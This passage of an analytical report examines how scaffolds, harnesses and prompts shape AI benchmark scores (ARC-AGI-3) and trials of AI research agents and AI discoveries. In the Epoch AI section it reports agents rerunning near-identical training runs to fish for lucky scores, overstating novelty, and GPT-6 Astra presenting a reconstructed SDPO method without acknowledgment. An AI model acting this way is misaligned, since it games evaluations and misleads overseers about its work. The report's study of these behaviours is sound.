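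Comparing public and hidden scores is a common way to look for overfitting, but it requires knowing which set is harder. The Foundation's documents are inconsistent on this. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the hidden games as significantly more difficult, while ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Without a special scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private one, so a drop of that size can occur even when no scaffold has been tuned to the public games.

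### What counts as a general scaffold

Developers have objected that the Foundation's rule also excludes scaffolds that contain nothing specific to the games. An early dispute concerned Symbolica, an AI company that published a result soon after the launch. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a Hacker News discussion, the commenter lairv wrote that Symbolica's developers maintained their scaffold was not specific to ARC-AGI. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, replied there that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts. The two sides may have meant different parts of the system, since the software that runs the agents can be general even if the prompts were written for these games.

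A harder case is a scaffold in which people supply a method of inquiry and the model has to find the rules and the strategy. Schema, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, works in this way:

1. The model decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties to track.
2. It writes the rules of the game, as it currently understands them, as a program.
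3. It tests the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far.
4. It plans its next moves inside the program, plays them and revises the rules if the game behaves differently.

Zeng and colleagues report that Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, when the best official score was 7.78%. The two figures are not directly comparable because Schema's score is self-reported and comes from games its designers could study. Zeng and colleagues also used the stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the higher result, which can only raise the total.

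Even so, a procedure like Schema's contains no rules or solutions for any particular game, so it is a research procedure in the terms used earlier for published prompts. Its designers contributed the idea of treating each game as a small physical system with laws to discover, and left the model to discover them. The score is good evidence that these models can find a game's rules when told how to look for them, but little evidence that they would use that method unprompted.

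*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes competition agents that used a similar idea with much less compute. They were built on an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and ran for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access. Each agent tested guesses about the rules with short bursts of moves. It saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which remained available after older text dropped out of the context window. The best submission scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

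Frieder credits the combination of many choices, including further training of the model for one of the selected submissions, rather than any single component. For a rough comparison, ARC Prize's *Results* lists 5.81% for the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Because the two models differ, it is impossible to say how much of the gap is due to Frieder's scaffold.

Strands Agents, which makes general agent software, also reports a high score, 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its open-source toolkit. This was presumably on the public games, since outside developers cannot run the others. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives an official score of 30.16%. If the toolkit contains nothing written for the games, its result is a stronger objection to the Foundation's rule than Schema. But the company has a commercial interest in the idea that scaffolds matter, and its claim needs the same check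 that Chollet recommended for Symbolica's.

### What the adapted setup changed

In July 2026, OpenAI raised a different objection, that the official setup was itself a poor scaffold. Its staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% when it had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics. They examined its games and found two causes. The test program discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. The program also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

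OpenAI kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and replaced the deletion of old messages with compaction, in which the system summarises the earlier conversation. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI said that it uses both settings in its own products and trains its models to work with them.

The news site The Decoder reported that ARC Prize responded by defending a single approach without provider-specific settings, on the grounds that it keeps comparisons fair. By September, ARC Prize had decided to report results both with and without such settings. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a Standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations.

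GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. Developers can set how much private reasoning a model does before it answers. On the standard setup, scores rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum, while on the adapted setup they stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of effort. The model did well on the adapted setup even with reasoning switched off, and the adapted runs cost less.

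On the standard setup, Astra unexpectedly scored higher with no private reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). Without private reasoning, a model may write more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the program keeps. Each score comes from a single run, so the difference might also be partly due to chance.

The adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, gives the model no advice on how to play. The 37-point gain seems to have come from letting the model remember what it had already worked out. Human design thus made a large difference without adding any domain knowledge, so strategy alone may not explain the gain on TR87.

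Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the scores came from different setups. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did so too. Sol's score came from the standard setup, where Astra scored 62.7%. This is still an improvement of 54.9 percentage points in about two months.

Official scores rose quickly through the year on either setup. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% around the start of June and Opus 5 30.16% in July. The most recent models compare as follows:

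| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ARC-AGI-3 scores in a single column without saying which setup produced each one. Its 97.72% for Fable 5.2 must be an adapted score, since the model got 81.2% on the standard setup.

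Which of the two November models scores higher depends on the setup. Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points when a model has to rely on its own notes, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads by about 2 when it can keep its reasoning. The 2-point gap is small for single runs so near the maximum. The 11-point gap is large enough to matter, but it may reflect how well each model writes notes to itself as much as how well it works out the games. ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to manage under the standard conditions. That is a reasonable demand, but the standard score is a poor estimate of what customers get from a product that keeps its reasoning.

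### How scaffold ideas end up inside models

A model given a bare prompt still has the help it received in training, and the Foundation expects some of that help to come from scaffolds. It expects the best scaffold ideas, if they are general enough, to move into the models or into the companies' own systems behind the public interface. Its example is chain-of-thought reasoning. By its account, outside researchers first wrapped this technique around GPT-3, OpenAI then developed it internally, and in 2024 the company sold it as part of a model, o1. Users no longer have to ask for step-by-step reasoning, because o1 does it even when given a one-line question.

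Something similar may have happened with the method behind Schema. In July, its designers had to set up a process for the model to write down a game's rules in exact form and plan with them. In September, GPT-6 Astra did much of this on the standard setup without being told to. ARC Prize found that the model's notes recorded each game's rules and plans in a compact notation of its own. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", lists in order two changes to two coloured mechanisms.

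When ARC Prize also gave Astra a place to run code, the model built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. These observations do not show whether OpenAI trained the model to do this or whether the behavior came with greater general ability.

Training can also supply the kind of help that the official leaderboard is meant to exclude. The Foundation suspects that this happened with its earlier puzzles, in which a model must find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Gemini 3 received the grids as numbers, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colour each number stood for. Its reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as in ARC-AGI, so the model had probably seen a lot of ARC-AGI data in training.

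Claude Opus 5's jump to 30% in July raised the same suspicion. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but accepts that the Witness results cannot show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, replied that the results do not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning, and that a game with familiar mechanics may not test novelty.

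If Ning is right, people prepared Opus 5 for the games through its training, and keeping the prompt to five sentences did not prevent this. Such help is harder to detect than help in a scaffold. Chollet could cite Symbolica's published prompts as evidence for his case against it, but nobody outside Anthropic can inspect Opus 5's training data.

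## Trials of open-ended AI research with general instructions only

Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game is a small part of a researcher's job, and some evaluators have tried to test more of that job. In their trials, an agent gets a question with no hints about the answer. The instructions are general enough to accompany many other questions, but they are seldom minimal, because most also contain a research procedure, quality standards or advice on how to think.

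### A hidden-rule game with a tuned prompt

*Numberwang*, a pilot experiment from January 2025, adapted a game that the psychologist Peter Wason had used to study how people test hypotheses. A hidden rule, such as "the list must contain an odd number of odd numbers", determined which lists of integers were acceptable. A model started with three acceptable lists. It could then propose five more lists and learn which followed the rule, up to 19 times, before giving its final answer. Eleven models each tried ten rules, once per rule.

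The experimenters' prompt included plenty of guidance on method but no information about the rules. In it, they asked for six simple hypotheses in each round, recommended tests that could prove a hypothesis wrong, and warned against confirmation bias, the habit of looking only for evidence that supports what one already believes. They spent about seven hours revising the prompt.

On average the models found 11% of the rules. Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four of the ten, OpenAI's o1-preview found three, and no other model found more than one. Sonnet's lead was not reliable, since in two reruns it scored 30%, the same as o1-preview. The experimenters had also revised the prompt largely with Sonnet, and they acknowledged that it might suit Sonnet best. Gideoni and colleagues suspected the same of ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing prompt. A prompt can therefore favour one model even if every sentence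 in it is general and every model gets the same words. Evaluators could avoid this by developing the prompt with a model that is not in the comparison.

The score also partly reflected formatting, because in about a quarter of cases, mostly with the smaller models, the output was not valid JSON, the strict notation that the prompt required. The warning about confirmation bias also had little effect. Models often did not try to disprove their hypotheses, and some kept a failing one by adding special cases. Agents with far greater resources behaved similarly in 2026.

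### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents real research questions to avoid the weaknesses of two common evaluation designs. Automatically scored tasks leave out questions whose scoring nobody can specify in advance. Blind peer review can handle such questions, but it is very noisy. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the results suggested that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

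Their alternative is the shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the findings, and the graders have spent months working on the question.

One question, called Personas, was whether people can control a language model's personality through its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training a copy of a model on cheerful text and subtracting the original weights from the new ones gives a direction in the space of possible weights. Moving the weights further in that direction might make the model more cheerful. The agent had to investigate whether such directions are independent of each other and whether people can combine them.

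The other question, called TabPFN, concerned neural networks that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the differences are harmless, without access to the correct answers for the new data.

Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, further credit for GPUs, a virtual machine and open access to the web. They could also delegate work to subagents.

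### What the instructions contained

Kirgis and colleagues write that none of their guidance was specific to either question. This is true of the procedural rules, which told the agents to

- explore for at least 48 hours before starting to write, unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient;
- get reviews from a subagent that could see only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form, and from three outside AI reviewing tools;
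- double-check the work of subagents;
- stay within limits on the length of the paper and the abstract;
- make use of any budget that remained.

The researchers added some of these rules, the instructions to explore, after agents in two pilot runs on the same two questions committed to an approach too early. They kept only changes that would suit machine learning research in general. Even so, the questions were not strictly held-out tasks, because the scaffold's designers had already watched agents fail at them. If this had any effect, it probably helped the agents, which makes their later failure more informative.

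The two briefs contained more domain knowledge than the rules did. The original authors wrote them without hinting at promising approaches, but the Personas brief dismissed one established way of steering models and required a method based on weights. The TabPFN brief explained why existing detectors fall short. It also listed four features of these networks that a new detector could use, and said that ignoring them would be "leaving signal on the table".

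That advice may not have helped. A brief can influence where an agent looks even if it doesn't reveal the solution, and here the agent tested several signals from inside the network, none of which worked. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, said in a review of the result that such signals don't work, citing personal experience in the field.

People intervened three times:

1. They patched a bug that crashed OpenClaw when it ran Anthropic's reasoning models. The patch restarted the session with a short summary, 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, and the agent lost some context each time.
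2. They extended the original five-day deadline by 24 hours, after both agents had handed in drafts that their own reviewing subagents rated "Weak Reject".
3. They asked the agents to rewrite their papers, which were close to unreadable, in a more accessible way.

None of these supplied a research idea, although the last pointed out a fault that the agents had not fixed themselves.

### Two rejections

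The original authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven coauthors who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but this did not happen. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

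Problems began when those hypotheses failed. The TabPFN agent tried a handful of signals and concluded that looking inside the network offers no advantage. Nguyen called this inference a "proof by example" fallacy. In its paper, the agent also recommended a simpler detector that beat two established ones on artificial data. But on real data, the detector's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where guessing scores 0.5, and Nguyen thought the method largely repeated earlier work.

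David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, objected that the agent had picked its personality traits by hand and written its own small datasets. It had also trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words, which is close to circular. One result did interest the authors. Training a model on harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, but the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not.

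The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa remarked in an aside that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which would be an unfair standard for a different but valid answer. But the verdict does not depend on this, because both papers exceeded the nine-page limit and NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. They have published the reviews, so other experts can check the judgment.

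### Five recurring failures

From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five failures:

1. The agents misjudged what publishable research requires. They tested hypotheses on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets and took a failure there as decisive.
2. They responded to criticism without creativity. When AI reviewers found fault with the design of a study, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims.
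3. They did not start again after reaching a dead end. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed course after that, with more than 100 hours left.
4. They managed their resources badly. Both spent less than half of their credit for model calls, and one declared its project finished seven hours early, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
5. They stopped following instructions. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of open exploration and settled on a method after five. One agent never used the paid review it had been allotted.

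The AI reviews contained many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. The agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But they listed fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them as equally important. Both agents also relied too heavily on the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of the tools, which had judged early drafts favourably. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a trial in which agents were given written guidelines for each stage of research, warns against trusting that reviewer alone. Both agents' papers deserved rejection, so their trial cannot show whether the stricter reviewers would have recognised a good paper.

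The agents had to produce a paper and could not abstain, which may have caused some of the trouble. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this requirement may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards a paper about a negative result. Even a minimal prompt specifies an output format, so it can influence the research in the same way.

A subagent could waive the 48-hour rule, whereas the AI Scientist enforces its stages in code. Without waivers, the agents would have explored for longer, but they might have spent the extra time on more experiments that were too small to be conclusive.

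### Missing ability or poor scaffold

Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators whether a better scaffold could prevent a failure. Three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no. Doubt about the scaffold was reasonable, because a poor match between model and scaffold can ruin a run, as happened in an early pilot when GPT-5.3 Codex could not use OpenClaw effectively. The crash bug is a less likely cause of the failures, because it occurred almost three times as often in the TabPFN run as in the Personas run, yet both failed in much the same way.

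The researchers tested this doubt directly by repeating the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for its models. The agent reread a single file of instructions on every turn. If it stopped with time and money left, an outer loop had another copy of the model review the paper, then restarted the agent with that review.

The second agent failed in similar ways. Its experiments were too small, it made no new contribution, and its draft had badly formatted figures. It also mismanaged its budget, but in the opposite direction, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. But it did find a dataset with a real shift, while the first agents had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

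The repeat makes it unlikely that the crash bug, or some quirk of OpenClaw or Opus 4.8, explains the result. It is weaker evidence against the instructions being the cause, because the second agent received nearly all of the same ones and could have been misdirected in the same way. The researchers also put less work into adapting the Codex scaffold, and the repeat was a single run on one question.

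Some of the five failures would be easy to fix with a scaffold. A few lines of code could reject a paper that is too long or ration the credit by day, so these lapses are little evidence of research ability. A program could also force the agent to start afresh periodically. It would be much harder to write a general rule for when six failed signals are enough evidence to give up. Whoever wrote it would be supplying some of the judgment that the trial is meant to test, so a better paper would be weaker evidence about the model.

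The researchers gave Claude Fable 5 the logs of the pilot runs and asked it to improve the scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on single observations, and none of the changes seemed to address the main problems.

Agents built on the same model have done well when they had a benchmark to guide them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Opus 4.8 devise training methods against ten measurable faults, such as deception. The best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. This suggests that the agents in the shadow evaluation were limited more by the lack of a way to tell whether they were making progress than by a lack of ideas. The comparison is loose, though, because the scaffolds and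 tasks differed.

Models may since have gained abilities they lacked in mid-2026. To support their diagnosis, Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which Opus 4.8 and two other models did not improve at a complex board game over 30 attempts, even with a place to keep notes. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models improve substantially over 10 playthroughs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation group METR in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

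### Little code but many instructions

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports four earlier attempts at Lossfunk to have models turn an idea into a paper. The aim was to see how far the models could get with minimal code scaffolding and only basic tools. Six agents, all running Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated ideas, proposed hypotheses, planned experiments, evaluated the output, decided on revisions and outlined the paper. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the experiments and wrote the text.

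The system was a prompt pipeline with minimal code, and its human design was in the prompts. Each agent's prompt contained a list of files and tools, an output format, guidelines for its particular task and a step-by-step process.

People also did much of the selecting. An agent combined more than 135 published papers in pairs to produce ideas, and four reviewing prompts helped shorten the list. Trehan and Chopra then asked the people who wrote the source papers about the quality and feasibility of the ideas, and chose four to pursue.

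Three of the four failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth tested whether inconsistency among a model's answers can reveal a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Agents4Science accepted the resulting paper, which showed that this detection method has fundamental limits. Two AI reviewers and the human reviewer gave the paper a 4, a borderline accept, and the third AI reviewer gave it a 6.

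On the conference's checklist, Trehan and Chopra reported that AI did at least 95% of the writing, and described their own role as a final "sanity check" and minor copy-editing. In their longer account, they mention two rounds of editing with Claude Code, the second to tone down overoptimistic claims. People also ended most of the failed experiments before the revision agent could act. These decisions affected which studies continued and what the paper claimed, but the checklist percentages hardly reflect them.

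The models, which were older than those in the shadow evaluation, also drifted from their instructions. In one attempt, Claude Code was supposed to combine two specific methods for planning in a simulated world. When the training run hit its limits after 1% of the steps, Claude Code replaced the design with a simpler, more familiar one. In another, it ignored an instruction to look for the latest version of a library and installed an old standard one. Trehan and Chopra responded by adding more procedure, including session logs, a shared settings file and a rule to test code before running it.

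One success in four attempts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 81% for the success rate. People had already selected the ideas behind these attempts with expert advice, so the rate for the system's unselected ideas would probably be lower. The acceptance is consistent with the two rejections in the shadow evaluation, because NeurIPS papers have to meet a higher standard.

### A training method that the models had not seen

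A trial by the research group Epoch AI falls between an open question and a task with a fixed score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents had to invent a technique for post-training, the further training of a model already trained to predict text. Their techniques were measured against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had been exposed to the SDPO paper.

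The agents had to develop something novel that beat a strong existing baseline. Each started with a codebase and 3,000 GPU-hours but had no internet access. The task description contains no information about SDPO's solution. Owen and Bye summarise the prompt without quoting it, so it is unclear how much procedural advice came with it.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, and at equal training times it achieved only 15%. Even this small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Fable 5 may have been at a disadvantage, since Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

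Both agents inflated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score well by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both agents also exaggerated how new their methods were in their write-ups. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant cheating of this kind, and their agents readily gave up attractive claims. One possible reason is that a lucky run can raise a numerical score, while a reviewer looks at the whole argument. The difference might also come from the models.

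Epoch AI then tested models that had more information. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out during the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score in the study with a partial reconstruction of SDPO, which it did not acknowledge, though it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate run, Fable 5 received the full text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original result.

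These extra runs gave agents the largest possible hint, the SDPO paper itself. No model that had the paper came close to SDPO's full gain, so part of the failure must lie in carrying out the method, not only in a lack of ideas. This is consistent with the good engineering in the shadow evaluation, because running hundreds of experiments without a crash is easier than getting a delicate training method to work as well as its inventors did.

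### How researchers measure an agent's creativity

Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or became fixated on an early conclusion. In two other papers from 2026, researchers tried to measure creativity directly. Both papers start from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to whoever has them and ideas that are new to the world.

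In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied ten Kaggle competitions. They defined P-creativity as novelty compared with the agent's earlier solutions in the same run, and H-creativity as novelty compared with human solutions to the same task, which numbered 877 to 3,747 per competition. GPT-5 scored both from 0 to 4. They measured usefulness separately, by whether the code ran and how much it improved the result.

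| Solutions | Average H-creativity | Runs at medal level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in AIDE | 1.42 | 21% |
| Qwen3-32B in AIDE | 0.84 | 11% |
| Human gold medal level | 0.74 | – |
| Human bronze medal level | 0.29 | – |

GPT-5's solutions were thus nearly twice as novel as those of the best humans, but usually worse. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap in novelty. The human medal-level solutions date from after the competitions ended, when anyone could read and build on others' work, so they were bound to resemble earlier solutions. GPT-5 also did the scoring. Its P-creativity scores agreed fairly well with human ratings of 300 solutions (a correlation of 0.73), and it did not favour its own work, but the human ratings did not cover H-creativity.

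When an agent reached a very novel solution that performed badly, it kept refining that solution 87% of the time, usually without improving it. In one run on cassava leaf diseases, accuracy stayed the same for six solutions in a row. This resembles the failure to start again in the shadow evaluation, but AIDE always builds on its best solution so far, so the scaffold may have caused this behavior. The scaffold clearly influenced P-creativity, which was lower for Qwen3-32B in AIRA-dojo than in AIDE throughout the runs.

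Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research*, ran six models for 100 rounds each on Karpathy's *autoresearch* task, whose instruction file suggests no particular improvements. They calculated four proportions for each model:

- Valueness is the share of changes that improved the result, and ranged from 0.22 to 0.28.
- Exact-match P-novelty is the share of changes that the model had not already tried with the same values. It ranged from 0.84 to 0.96.
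- Variable-level P-novelty is the share that altered a setting, or combination of settings, which the model had not altered before. It ranged from 0.22 for GPT-5.5 to 0.48 for Kimi K3.
- H-novelty is the share that the model's reasoning did not attribute to a specific outside source. It ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 for the four models whose reasoning was available.

Two of these are weak measures of originality. Under exact-match novelty, changing a learning rate from 0.008 to 0.0081 would count as new. H-novelty depends on the model naming its sources. Astra did not mention SDPO in Epoch AI's trial, which shows how a borrowed idea could be counted as new.

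Variable-level novelty is more interesting because it measures how widely a model explores. Models that explored more widely also tended to improve the training code more, with a correlation of 0.79. But with only six models the p-value was 0.063, and this was the strongest of four correlations that Zhao and colleagues tested. They also found that rounds in which a model changed a setting for the first time made up 37% of all rounds and produced 63% of the total improvement. Timing could explain part of this, because first-time changes tend to come early, when large improvements are easier to find.

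Bhushan and colleagues found almost no relation between changes in novelty and changes in performance from one solution to the next. The two results are compatible, since a model could benefit from exploring widely over a whole run even if a novel step seldom improves performance immediately. To test whether exploration causes better results, researchers would have to make the same model explore more and check whether its results improve. Zhao and colleagues say they plan to do this but have not yet done so.

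### What a few runs can establish

A good answer to a research question is stronger evidence of a model's ability if the prompt contained only the question and general rules. Graders could still misjudge the answer, but the idea is unlikely to have come from the prompt. A bad answer is harder to interpret, because different general rules might have worked better.

The small number of runs also makes the results harder to interpret. Before the shadow evaluation, the collaborators' median estimate was that an agent had a 30% chance of a weak accept or better. If that estimate was right and the outcomes on the two questions were independent, both papers would fail 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so two rejections alone are no reason to abandon it. The low scores and the logs are better evidence, because they show that the agents were far below the standard and went wrong in similar ways.

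The shadow evaluation also did not test human researchers under the same conditions. The original authors spent months on their papers, used far more GPU time and could choose what to work on. Many researchers given the same briefs, six days and the same budget might also have written papers that deserved rejection. Testing such a group would help to separate the difficulty of the task from the weaknesses of the agents.

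It would also be useful to give some agents the main idea of the original paper. If these agents wrote a good paper, the other agents had probably lacked the idea, but if they also failed, the problem would be execution or judgment. Epoch AI ran a version of this test, but Kirgis and colleagues did not.

These trials also don't test whether an agent can choose a good question, which is one of the most important parts of research. In both the shadow evaluation and Epoch AI's trial, people chose a problem they already knew was worth solving. In Epoch AI's case, at least, they also knew it had a solution.

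Larger samples are difficult mainly because each new question in a shadow evaluation costs thousands of dollars and takes days of an expert's time. In mathematics, by contrast, a program can check a formal proof, so a developer can give a model thousands of problems with a single prompt each and count how many it solves.

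## Reported discoveries in mathematics and science

Most public claims that an AI system has discovered something come from case reports, in which a company or a research team describes a success. The reports differ so much in what they include that comparing them requires asking the same questions of each:

- Who chose the problem?
- What did the prompt contain?
- How many attempts did the system make?
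- Who picked out the good answer?
- What did the team disclose?

### A question from microbiologists who knew the answer

In February 2025, Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on Gemini that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and colleagues at Imperial College London gave it a question about how bacteria share genes, including antibiotic resistance genes. They had already found the answer in the laboratory but had not published it.

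The question concerned cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that move between bacteria with the help of phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A cf-PICI makes its own protein shell but needs a phage's tail to get its DNA into a new cell. Most phages infect only a narrow range of bacteria, yet the same cf-PICIs turn up in quite different species, and the researchers asked why. Two days later the system returned five hypotheses. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched the unpublished finding that cf-PICIs can use tails from several kinds of phage and so reach hosts that no single phage could.

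Penadés, Gottweis and colleagues describe the test in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer crucial to bacterial evolution* (2025). Their prompt was about a page long and contained background, references and the question, but not the finding. However, New Scientist reported in 2025 that the system had also received the group's 2023 paper, whose title already states that cf-PICIs steal phage tails to spread in nature. At the time, the researchers thought a cf-PICI could take a tail only from a phage infecting the same cell. The system had to go beyond this restriction, but it did not have to come up with the idea of stolen tails.

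Penadés replied that everything had been published, but in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together. This is a reasonable defence, because combining published findings is a large part of research and the group had needed years to reach the answer and confirm it. Penadés also found the other four hypotheses sensible, and the group began working on one it had never considered.

The system ranked the right answer first, so nobody had to pick it out with hindsight. But the researchers chose a question they knew had an answer, and they knew which earlier work was relevant. A second run without the 2023 paper would have shown how much that paper contributed.

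### A warm-up problem in black-hole physics

OpenAI's *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a researcher helped the model by giving it a second, easier problem. The physicist Alexandru Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro to find the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole, meaning the transformations that turn every solution of the equation into another solution. Lupsasca had recently found a hidden set of these symmetries, so he knew what the answer should be.

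At first, the model wrongly answered that the equation had no interesting symmetries. Lupsasca then gave it the same problem in flat space, without the black hole, and the model solved it. When Lupsasca returned to the original problem in the same conversation, the model found the correct symmetries.

GPT-5 succeeded only after working on an easier warm-up problem, but it is less certain that the warm-up caused the success. A model that solved the hard problem half the time without help could also fail once and then succeed. Separating the two explanations would require repeated runs with and without the easier problem.

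If the warm-up did help, it may have done so both as a general research procedure and as a source of expert knowledge. Solving a simple case first is standard practice, and a scaffold could require it for any problem, much as Huang and Yang argued that one of many agents would have tried induction anyway. But choosing this case took knowledge of the field, since the flat-space equation has symmetries with a similar structure. Lupsasca also knew that the first answer was wrong. A physicist without that knowledge might have accepted it, and there would have been no success to report.

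### Hundreds of proofs from mostly single prompts

People contributed much less to most of the results that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributed the results to an internal model. The release contained 722 papers on 372 open problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

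The model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9.3%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) write in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 234 problems, or 5.9% of the 4,000. They report that the average result used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

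These results weaken the claim that an AI discovery needs human ideas in the prompt. In the co-scientist and black-hole cases, the people who wrote the prompts knew the answer and could steer the AI towards it, deliberately or not. Nobody knew the answers to OpenAI's problems. An expert could still have suggested a promising technique for each one, but at one hour per problem, 4,000 hints would take a full-time mathematician about two years, and few mathematicians could give useful advice in so many fields. General advice, such as an instruction to look for a counterexample, would have been easy to add but would have left nearly all the mathematical work to the model. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples.

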